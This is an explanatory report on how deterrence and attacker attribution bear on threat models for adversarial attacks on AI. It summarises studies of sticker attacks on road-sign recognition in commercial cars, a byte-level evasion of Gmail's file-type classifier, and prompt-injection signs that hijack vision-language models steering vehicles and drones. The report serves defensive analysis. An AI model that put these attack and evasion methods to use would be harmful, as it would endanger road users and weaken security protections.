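# How deterrence and attacker attribution should change threat models for adversarial attacks on AI

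## What a threat model is, and what attribution and deterrence add to it

People can deliberately fool machine-learning systems, for example by altering a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it, or by rewording a message so that a filter lets it through. Researchers call these adversarial attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers mostly study whether an attack works, and much less often what happens to the attacker.

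Drivers can see an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign at a junction in daylight, and a shop camera or the cars he hopes to fool may film him. An attacker who sends inputs to an online model can work from home, possibly in another country, through an account she opened with a prepaid phone number. If the operator closes the account, she can open another. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of how to manipulate crowdsourced fact-checking, estimates the cost of an attack much like hers. The estimate includes training a model, acquiring accounts and casting votes, but not damage to the attacker's reputation, because the accounts are disposable.

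### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made to cause a machine-learning model to err. This broad definition, adopted by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, includes inputs that look abnormal and inputs that are not based on an existing one, such as a spam image composed from scratch to evade a filter. Much of the research literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small and preferably invisible change to an input that the model had handled correctly.

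Robustness is how well a model keeps working on inputs chosen by an attacker. To measure it, researchers usually take each ordinary test input x, with correct label y, and search for a change δ, no bigger than some limit ε, that makes the model give a wrong answer on x + δ. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the convention that a network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of the altered inputs correctly. Because every input in such a test is attacked, the attack rate, meaning the share of a system's inputs that someone attacks, is in effect 100%, whatever it may be in deployment.

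Attacks also differ by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model, often a substitute they built themselves, and uses it against another model they cannot inspect.

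Textbooks present these attacks as levels of difficulty, but the attacks also differ in the traces they leave. A black-box attacker may leave hundreds of odd queries in the operator's logs. A transfer attacker can do nearly all the work privately on a substitute model and contact the target only once, to deliver the result, though some methods first query the target to train the substitute. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports tests of nine transfer attacks across 181 models and concludes that earlier work had severely underestimated such attacks, especially against defended targets.

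### What a threat model usually contains, and what it leaves out

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In research on machine learning, it normally has three parts. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists these as the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box. Capabilities cover what the attacker can alter, such as the training data or only the inputs that reach the finished model.

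Recent work defines these parts more finely but adds none that matter for punishment. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who collude, describes each attacker by role, objective, willingness to break the rules, adaptation to defences, knowledge of the model, number of queries and knowledge of the data. The list omits what the attack costs, whether anyone could identify the attacker, and what would happen if they did. Cost appears elsewhere in the survey, as a reason for two attackers to share the expense of querying a model.

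Threat models usually omit the money, time and skill an attack takes, the attacker's risk of being identified, and the punishment the attacker expects. Grosse and colleagues argue for including the resources an attack takes, on the ground that people attack only when the benefit outweighs them. Their survey of 271 practitioners also found that research tends to assume attackers have more access than they would get in practice.

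The last is repeat play, meaning that attacker and defender meet more than once. An attacker who wants to attack again can be deterred by the threat of losing that chance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) gives the example of an advertiser who, if detected, is banned and loses all future advertisements. Repetition also raises the total risk of detection. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), experts put the chance of detecting the attacker behind a single denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic, at 0.2%. If each attack carries that risk independently, a hundred of them carry a risk of about 18%. The attacker in that example is a rival company, for which exposure would bring an expected €550,000 in reputational costs alone, a loss that the owner of a disposable account would not face.

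Security research outside machine learning has taken attackers' incentives and risks into account for decades. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) describes how to list every route to an attacker's goal and mark each with its price, legality or risk, and argues that the result means little without considering who the attackers are. *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, includes the chance of being caught and the penalty in the attacker's profit calculation. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for computer systems in general, asks organisations to estimate how likely an adversary is to start an attack and allows "explicit consideration of deterrence".

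The omission is reasonable when the goal is to test a system against the worst case, which is the main purpose of studying white-box attacks. NIST acknowledges that these attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Researchers can test whether a defence can fail without asking who would bother to break it, but anyone deciding whether to pay for the defence needs to ask.

### From attack to punishment

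Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to be caught and punished. Criminologists describe the threat of punishment by its certainty, the chance of being caught or punished, and its severity, the size of the punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence* breaks certainty into a series of conditional probabilities, starting with the chance of apprehension and then the chance of conviction given apprehension. For attacks on AI systems, the series has five probabilities.

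1. Someone notices the attack, and sees that it was an attack and not an ordinary error.
2. Someone identifies the attacker.
3. The conduct is an offence where the attacker can be reached.
4. A penalty follows.
5. The attacker expected all this beforehand.

The second link is attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack to the standard that a given response requires. To suspend an account, a platform needs to tie the attack only to that account, but a prosecutor needs to tie it to a person with evidence that will stand up in court. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls attribution necessary but not sufficient for deterring attackers, and the rest of the chain shows why it is not sufficient.

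Some invented numbers make the point. Each figure below is a probability given that the earlier links have held.

| Link | Sticker on a road sign | Inputs to an online model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the attack | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Someone identifies the attacker | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| The conduct is an offence | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A penalty follows | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of punishment (product) | 0.18 | 0.0006 |

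The man at the junction faces an 18% chance of punishment and the woman at her keyboard 0.06%. His risk is 300 times hers, although no single link differs by more than 25 times. Multiplying the links also lets us compare ways to raise her risk. If legislators made every such online attack an offence and courts punished every identified attacker, her risk would rise to only 0.6%. Raising the chance of identification from 2% to 20%, without changing the law or the courts, would have the same effect.

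The fifth link is left out of the multiplication because it concerns belief. A 0.06% risk may stop someone who thinks the police can trace everything, even though an 18% risk does nothing to stop someone who thinks the cameras are dummies. Beliefs about penalties are often inaccurate. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Justice Department, notes that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes.

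Multiplying also leaves out the harm that each stage can do on its own. Someone who is arrested may lose friends, standing or a job even without a conviction, so, as Nagin points out, equal changes at different stages need not deter equally. For a person with a lot to lose, the product understates the threat.

Whether an attacker can be identified doesn't depend only on whether the attack happens in person or online. NIST recounts the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US federal prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an online identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Prosecutors had a suspect even though the identity checks were online. Someone who wants a benefit payment has to receive it somewhere, which leaves a trace that someone who only wants a model to fail need not leave. On the street, a masked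 man at three in the morning may be as hard to identify as any online account holder.

### Deterrence, target hardening and incapacitation

Besides punishing attackers, defenders can prevent attacks through target hardening, which means changing a system so that attacks fail or become harder. Examples include training a model on adversarial examples, adding a second sensor, and limiting the number of queries per account. Hardening works even on attackers who will never be identified or who do not care about prison. Deterrence acts on the decision to attack and leaves the system as weak as it was.

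Hardening and deterrence can look alike from outside, because a hardened target also puts people off. NIST reasons in its risk guide that adversaries who do not expect to succeed should not be expected to try. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, but the effect comes from the hardening and requires no attribution. A visible camera is less clear-cut, because it adds to the attacker's risk without making the sign any harder to deface.

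Incapacitation means stopping a known attacker from acting again. Prison stops a burglar for the length of the sentence, whether or not it deters anyone else. Closing an online attacker's account stops them only until they get another prepaid phone and register a new account. So if attacks fall after a wave of arrests, the arrests may have deterred other attackers, or the busiest attackers may just be in custody.

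Hardening and deterrence share one weakness, displacement, in which an attacker switches to another method, target or place when one becomes harder or riskier. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a person who wants to defeat a stop sign can knock it over. A model that resists adversarial stickers does not protect against that, but the threat of arrest for tampering with road signs applies to both attacks.

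### Five kinds of attacker

The same threat of punishment will deter some attackers more than others. NIST's risk guide sorts adversaries mainly by position, into insiders, outsiders, groups, organisations and nation-states. For deterrence, motive matters at least as much, and most attackers fall into five types.

- The opportunist attacks because the chance is there, out of boredom, annoyance or curiosity. The gain is small, so a modest risk may outweigh it, unless the act is so impulsive that no weighing takes place. Bored graduate students, in Schneier's example, usually stay away from illegal methods altogether.
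- The profit-seeking criminal treats punishment as a cost of business. Risk raises the price: O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a worked example of an attack tree, rates burglary as expensive because nobody will risk jail for a small fee. A large enough reward still covers it, and a safer method will attract the same person.
- The ideologue attacks for a cause, may want the publicity that a trial brings, and in the extreme case will die for it. Buldas and colleagues concede that terrorism fits badly into a model that measures everything in money.
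- The state agent works under the protection of a government that will not hand them over, so any threat has to be aimed at the government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit itself in advance to economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences for attacks on its AI systems.
- The insider, an employee or contractor, is on a short list of suspects from the start and has a job and a clean record to lose. Against that, insiders have legitimate access and often know what the logs record.

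The types overlap, since a criminal gang may bribe an insider and a state may hire the gang. Attackers also have reasons for secrecy other than fear of punishment, as when a spy hides to keep access. On the scale in NIST's risk guide, the least committed adversaries are unconcerned about detection, more committed ones are very concerned about it, and the most committed care only to the extent that exposure would stop them from finishing. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that high-grade attackers take extraordinary measures to keep even the existence of a successful attack secret. If the victim never learns of the attack, it can't identify or punish the attacker.

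### Two ways to get it wrong

A company that ignores deterrence may spend engineering effort on attacks that hardly anyone will risk. Training a model to resist adversarial examples also tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a car encounters far more ordinary signs than doctored ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge and finds that for some of them the cost of building a robust model is not justified.

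A company that relies on deterrence may leave a system open to the attackers whom deterrence does not reach. The same paper acknowledges that robust models can be worthwhile where a successful attack costs orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake, as when an attacker arranges for a fraudulent payment to go to an uncooperative jurisdiction. The loss is large because the money cannot be recovered from that jurisdiction, and the attacker may well be out of reach there too.

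## What laboratory benchmarks and road tests assume about attackers

The tests that researchers use to rank defences measure the damage that an altered input does, but not what the alteration would cost the attacker or who might be watching.

### The standard formula and its leaders

Benchmarks for image classifiers mostly work in two steps, which Gilmer and colleagues found in well over fifty papers. For each test image, a program first looks for the most damaging change that the rules allow:

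δ* = arg max L(f(x + δ), y), over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As before, x is the input (here an image), y its correct label, δ the change and ε the limit on its size, which is written ‖δ‖. The model is f. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. "Arg max" picks out the δ that makes the loss largest, so δ* is the worst change within the limit. The benchmark then counts how often the model still gets the answer right:

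robust accuracy = average over all test images of 1[f(x + δ*) = y]

The term 1[...] equals 1 when the model labels the altered image correctly and 0 when it doesn't.

Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a limit of 8/255, the program can brighten or darken every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The ℓ2 measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image.

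In general, no efficient method finds the worst change, so the program uses a damaging one that may not be the worst. A robustness score is therefore an upper limit, and a better search may lower it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that proved weaker than reported under later attacks. To make scores comparable, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every model against AutoAttack, the same collection of white-box and black-box attacks. They also invite outsiders to try attacks tailored to a particular defence.

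In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The newest dated from 2024, and versions of one method from that year, MeanSparse, led all four rankings.

| Image set | Limit on the change | Leader's accuracy on ordinary images | Leader's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
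| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best defended ImageNet model still misclassifies more than a third of images when an attacker can change every pixel by up to four steps. The defense also lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

The formula constrains the attacker only through ε, which limits how different the altered image looks from the original. It leaves out the computing time an attack takes, the knowledge of the model it requires and the attacker's chance of arrest. It also assumes that the attacker can alter every pixel that a car's camera records, which the man at the junction couldn't do without access to the camera's output. From the pavement he can alter only the sign and its surroundings, though he can alter those as much as he likes.

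### The critique of 2018

Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton made the founding critique of these rules. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped establish the small-change test. The group argued that anyone who claims to improve security should start from what a real attacker is free to do, and they divided attackers into five classes.

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that no human could detect.
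- Content-preserving change: the attacker may alter the input in any way that keeps its content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a human would take for genuine. An example is a banned person who disguises herself to get past a face-recognition camera while guards look on.
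- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold whatever he likes up to its camera.

The standard formula comes closest to the first class, changes that people can't detect, but it fits badly. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible to people, yet the formula counts it as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to stay within this class, and "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but they can try a cruder change if a subtle one fails.

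Although the paper doesn't discuss deterrence, the risk of being caught helps determine which of its classes an attack belongs to. If the guards in the disguise example go home, the banned person moves from the third class to the fifth, because she no longer has to look like anyone in particular, even though the camera and the software haven't changed. Similarly, in the paper's discussion of licence plates, a driver who wants to defeat traffic cameras has a reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police pull him over for something else. But an altered plate that the software misreads would only send the photograph to a human reviewer. He would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, or with mud that looks accidental.

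In the best-known example, an attacker knocks over a stop sign instead of putting a subtle sticker on it. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, while the sticker takes expertise and may not work on the car that happens to come along. Gilmer and colleagues add that signs blow over in the wind and that some junctions lack the signs they should have, so makers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks them.

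They do grant that a subtle attacker "may have better deniability" and that the attack may last longer before anyone detects it. Both reduce the chance that anyone notices the attack, which is the first step toward punishment. If a subtler sticker cut that chance at the junction from 80% to 8%, the man's overall risk of punishment would fall from 18% to 1.8%.

But crude attacks are also deniable. People notice a fallen sign quickly, and may well blame the wind or a lorry. A computed pattern of stickers may go unnoticed for weeks, but once an investigator recognises it, nobody will believe it got there by accident. Which attack is safer for the attacker depends on how likely anyone is to examine the sign after a car has run past it.

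### The case for testing the worst case

The critique has good answers, some of which Goodfellow gave in dissenting passages of the same paper.

One reason to test the worst case is that the result doesn't depend on guesses about attackers. If no change within the limit can fool a model, it makes no difference whether the attacker is a student or an intelligence service, or whether the police would ever find him. A strong attacker can do everything a weak one can, so a defence that stops the strong one stops both. Guesses about attackers also go out of date, because the defender usually has to commit to a model first and attackers can then study it. Even a model that rarely makes errors can be easy to attack. Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step recipe for computing a harmful change. The errors it leads to are so rare that someone trying random inputs would practically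 never find one, but an attacker who follows the recipe finds them with high probability.

A benchmark score is valid only for changes within the benchmark's size limit, and that limit is itself a guess about attackers. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its own limit. When they altered only the background pixels, leaving the digits legible, the defence failed every time. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model. Half the time, six tries or fewer produced an error. The defence's high score against small changes did not show how it would perform against an attacker willing to make larger ones.

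Another answer is that attacks get easier. An attack that needs a specialist today may need only a download next year, and a carmaker's vehicles stay on the road for a decade or more. Anyone who leaves a weakness alone because it is hard to exploit has to keep checking that it is still hard. For the same reason, Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats, although they would give priority to situations that resemble real ones. Better tools don't make every part of an attack easier, though. Even if a free program designs the perfect sticker, someone still has to walk up to the sign and put it on. For remote attacks, where the attacker never ran much risk of being caught, better tools remove most of what stood in the way.

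Robustness also has uses beyond security. Attackers find errors that engineers may want to fix anyway for the sake of ordinary users. Researchers first studied small changes to inputs to learn how neural networks generalise, not for security. The changes were an easy source of new test cases, since a picture that differs only slightly from a labelled one should keep its label. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the test as a toy problem whose solution might help with harder ones. By 2018 that had largely not happened. The best solutions were trained directly to score well on the test, and the benefit didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. The scientific argument is a reason to fund the research, but a carmaker deciding what to put in next year's model needs evidence that the research helps its cars.

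Goodfellow thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He therefore thinks tests should approximate the conditions in which people will use the system. For stickers on road signs, that means testing them with real cars.

### From sticker experiments to commercial cars

Road signs became the standard example in 2017, when Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues fooled a sign-recognition model by putting conspicuous stickers on stop signs. Newspapers and technology sites reported that stickers could confuse self-driving cars. The experiment is more important to the history of the field than to assessing present risk, because it targeted research models, not cars on sale. In 2018 the group extended the method to object detectors, models that find a sign within a larger scene. The attack hid stop signs from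 the model it was designed for 63.5% of the time, and from other models 18.9% of the time.

Those figures come from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which also tested the 2018 attack and two later ones on commercial cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars, each from a different one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. Each attack was a pure transfer attack, built on two openly available AI models rather than the cars' own systems, and printed as stickers for a real sign. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons.

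All the attacks were hiding attacks, meant to stop the car from detecting a sign that was there. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car doing both, so there were five functions to attack. The team tested three attacks, each built on two models, against every function, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when the driver needed it.

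The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. Overall success was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for models their attackers couldn't inspect. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still recognised speed-limit signs under every attack. Published success rates did not predict well which attack would work. The 2018 sticker attack, with a published rate of 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' own test but failed on all four cars here.

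These odds are poor for an attacker who doesn't know which car will come along, but excellent for one who wants to fool that particular model at a stop sign and can find out which attack to use. The manufacturer has known which attack works since Wang and colleagues disclosed the flaw, but they withheld the car's name from the public. The attacks also took some skill to reproduce. None of the three groups that invented them had released their code, so Wang and colleagues, who are specialists, rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the inventors.

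The experiment could understate or overstate the threat. With only three runs, an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing every time. The estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023 counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. All four models use driver-assistance systems, which display signs on the dashboard for a person who can also look through the windscreen, so the 6.67% does not estimate how often a sticker would fool a driverless vehicle such as a robotaxi.

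### How a car's memory changes the odds

The laboratory tests left out cars' ability to store a sign they have detected, which may explain part of the gap between the laboratory and car park results. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign's type and location until they had driven past.

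The memory makes hiding a sign harder. One glimpse is enough for the car to store it, so the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. The opposite holds for making a false sign appear, where a single success is enough. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability s at each of m moments, independently. Then:

chance of hiding a real sign = s^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − s)^m

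The number of moments is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance over which the car can read the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store what it sees at each moment. A car at 30 mph would get ten moments over 30 metres if t were about 0.22 seconds. With ten moments, the two kinds of attack have very different results.

| Chance of success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
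|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | more than 99.99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | practically zero | 65% |

A test that averages over camera frames, as most earlier work did, would report 90% in the first row for both attacks.

Real moments are not independent, because conditions such as light may make an attack fail or work all the way down the road. If all moments succeeded or failed together, the 90% attack would hide the sign 90% of the time, so the range runs from 35% to 90%. Wang and colleagues measured success separately for each stretch of road instead of using a single figure for all moments. When tested on the model it was built to fool, the 2018 sticker attack hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, with an average of 56.8%. After allowing for memory, they estimated that it would hide the sign from a car 6.6% of the time. They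 estimated that another of the attacks, used against models it was not built on, would hide a sign 12.4% of the time and make the car detect a false one 64.2% of the time.

Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed in the car park. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the stop-sign function that two attacks defeated had it. These cars must differ from research models in some other way, but Wang and colleagues can't identify it because the software is closed. The cars were also driven slowly. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but only about three at 35 mph. The test therefore gave the cars roughly seven times as many chances to detect the sign as they would have had at 35 mph, so attacks that hide signs may work better on the road than they did in the car park.

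All this shifts attention from hiding attacks to false signs, which Wang and colleagues did not test on the four cars. Someone has to put a false sign in place, but doing so exposes the attacker less than one might expect. If a car remembers any sign it sees for one second, it will react to a false sign that is gone before the car reaches it, and a witness or a passing camera has little chance to record a sign displayed so briefly.

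### A production malware detector

The defender did much worse in a test on a deployed system that attackers can reach over a network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), most of them Google employees, attacked Gmail's scanner for malicious attachments with Google's permission. Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. Then a neural network called Magika identifies its file type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. An attacker who fools Magika doesn't have to fool the scanner for that file type, because the file is sent to a different one.

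Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Researchers computed which of those bytes most influenced Magika's output and changed only those in places the file format ignores, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common types, and the files opened and ran as before.

The 90% applies only to Magika. The team demonstrated the attack on Gmail as a whole once, under conditions that favoured it. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, removed ".pdf" from its name so that Gmail's other rules would not catch it, and sent it to another of their own accounts. It arrived and opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On some other systems, the attacker would have to persuade the victim to add ".pdf" back to the name.

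The result is not directly comparable with the 6.67% from the car park, because Google had published Magika and was running the same version in Gmail, which allowed the team to mount a white-box attack. When they used a single substitute model to attack a version that differed only in the random choices made during training, again changing ten bytes, success fell to 35%, but it rose back towards the original level as they added more substitutes. The file also reaches Magika exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas glare, distance and viewing angle can spoil a printed sticker. A malware author can also practise on a private computer for as long as necessary, while an attacker using a sticker needs access to a real car to practise on one.

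This case is also evidence against the view that attackers always have an easier option. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers have very rarely used computed adversarial examples against production systems, and that the usual explanation, as in 2018, is that another method is simpler. But they argue that the computed attack is simpler here, because disguising malware by hand is laborious. They adapted a published technique for attacking language models, mainly by letting it alter bytes in place instead of adding text at the end. In 2018, the claim that attacks would take less effort was mostly a forecast, but it now held for at least this system.

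Google has since deployed the team's defence, which scrambles the input with a secret key before the model processes it. Against it, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Attackers can still do better by repeatedly sending files to the real system and adjusting to its responses. But those files pass through Google's servers, where the company can log them and connect them to accounts. By making practising on substitute models less useful, the defence pushes a persistent attacker towards a method that leaves traces, a benefit the paper doesn't count.

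The paper measures an attacker's effort in bytes changed, and Nasr and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully capture it. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so changing a thousand of them is hardly more conspicuous than changing ten. As in the image benchmarks, this measure makes defences easy to compare but has little to do with what an attacker spends or risks.

### Vehicles steered by vision-language models

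Researchers have begun to build vehicles in which a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, chooses the next action. An attacker can try to control such a vehicle by showing the model written commands. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with such commands in front of models that control cars and drones. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it as an instruction. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes the work as the first academic study of such attacks on machines that act in the physical world.

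Wording alone was often not enough. In one example, a driving model ignored a sign reading "Proceed" and stopped for pedestrians, then obeyed the same word in different colours. So the team wrote a program that searches for effective wording, colours, fonts and positions together, looking for one sign that works across many views of a scene. Success rates reached 81.8% on a driving model called DriveLM, 95.5% on a drone that tracks objects, 72.8% on a drone choosing where to land and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* reports that the physical tests used small model vehicles and that success varied greatly with the AI model in control.

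Burbano and colleagues released their code and data, so others can use the attack as a benchmark for AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions). The benchmark measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Like robust accuracy, this rate doesn't account for what it takes to make the sign or the risk of standing in the street with it.

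The description of the attacker is more detailed and includes two ways to show the message. The attacker may control the place, for instance by owning a rooftop that a drone can see, or may bring a removable display. Afterwards he deletes the message "to remove evidence". So the team considered the risk of getting caught, but they assumed that deleting the message would eliminate it. But an owner who paints commands on his own roof would be fairly easy to identify. And a removable display works only if the vehicle's camera captures it, so a vehicle that stores its footage will still have a picture of the message after the display is gone. Jurors could also read a sign that says "Proceed" next to a crossing full of people, whereas they might need an expert to explain a patch of computed noise.

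Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested the older kind of attack, a computed pattern, on three driving models of this type, only in a simulator. In one scenario, the pattern fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter as a car travelling at 30 km/h approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, it fills a roadside billboard and is meant to make a car travelling at 85 km/h turn right into a concrete barrier. Across both scenarios, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the pattern.

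These are averages over frames, the measure that had misled earlier work on road signs. Fernandez and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row. At half a second per frame, that is three to four seconds, long enough for the car in the first scenario to cover about 30 metres. They also cite earlier research as showing that weaknesses found in simulation transfer reliably to physical systems. The car park results give reason to doubt this, since attacks that had worked well on research models mostly failed on complete cars. Neither study tested a vision-language model in a full-size production vehicle, so the high success rates apply to the models and not yet to any car on sale.

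Each pattern took about 6,000 queries to the model. An attacker with a copy of the model can run them in private, but one who uses someone else's service would leave about 6,000 entries in its logs. In the study, the attacker can use only existing advertising space, either by printing a poster or by breaking into a digital display. Someone has to go to the bus shelter to put up a poster, but if a display accepts advertisements over a network, an attacker could change the picture and attack a passing car from home, miles away.

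## Economic models of when attacks and defences pay

Putting up a poster in a bus shelter carries more risk of arrest than breaking into its digital display, but the break-in takes more skill. Economists compare such options by measuring the gain, effort and expected punishment on one scale. They can compare a defender's options the same way.

### The attacker's calculation

The standard model is that of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by a Chicago economist that first appeared in 1968. He assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility (satisfaction, averaged over the possible outcomes) than the best other use of the same time and resources. On this view people turn to crime because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motives do. In this report's symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

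EU = d × U(Y − F) + (1 − d) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, including any thrill, d is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty in money terms and U converts money into utility. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to Y − dF.

An attack on an AI system takes preparation and may fail. If it succeeds with probability s, brings a gain B and costs k to prepare, it pays when

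sB > k + dF

The preparation cost includes whatever the attacker could have earned in the same time. Since the attacker makes the decision, d and F are his estimates.

Suppose the man at the junction would gain $1,500 from making a car run a stop sign, and the penalty would be as bad for him as losing $10,000. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Removing the sign | Reliable sticker |
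|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, s | 1 | 0.9 |
| Preparation cost, k | $10 | $200 |
| Chance of punishment, d | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Profit without punishment | $1,490 | $1,150 |
| Profit with punishment | −$510 | $650 |

Without punishment, the attacker makes $340 more by removing the sign than by using the sticker. Once punishment is included, removal loses money but the sticker is still profitable. Removal's $340 advantage disappears if its chance of punishment is just 3.4 percentage points higher than the sticker's.

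Deterrence can therefore push attackers towards subtle methods. Becker's model allows for this switching, since the number of offences of one type depends partly on the penalties for competing types. The argument that nobody will bother with a sticker while he can knock the sign over therefore doesn't always hold, because the police may have made knocking it over too dangerous. But if a missing sign passes for storm damage and the risk of removing it drops below 8.4%, the attacker should go back to removing it.

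The attack is also profitable only if the sticker works often enough. At the 6.67% success rate from the car park tests, the attacker would expect to lose $600, or $100 if the police never punished anyone. With the threat of punishment, the sticker must succeed 47% of the time for the attacker to break even. An attacker who trusted the 51.6% average from the original laboratory papers would expect a small profit from stickers that fail on most cars, so inflated research results may encourage attackers as well as alarm defenders.

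An attack that fools a model can also make people more likely to suspect the attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* discusses a hat with a printed patch that stops face-recognition software from identifying the wearer. Guards who see the patch may guess that the wearer is hiding something, so the hat raises both s and d.

The woman at her keyboard in the earlier example had a 0.06% chance of being punished, so the same $10,000 penalty has an expected cost of $6 for her. If she stands to gain $1,500 and spends $200 on preparation, her attack pays at any success rate above 14%.

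### More arrests or heavier penalties

The inequality depends only on the product of d and F, so a legislature could in principle offset her low risk of punishment with a heavier penalty. The penalty would have to be about $833,000 for her to face the same $500 expected punishment as the man with the sticker.

Becker pointed out that catching offenders takes police, judges and juries. If offenders cared only about the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, a government would therefore do best to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. He saw a tendency towards this in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. One obstacle he noted is that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict.

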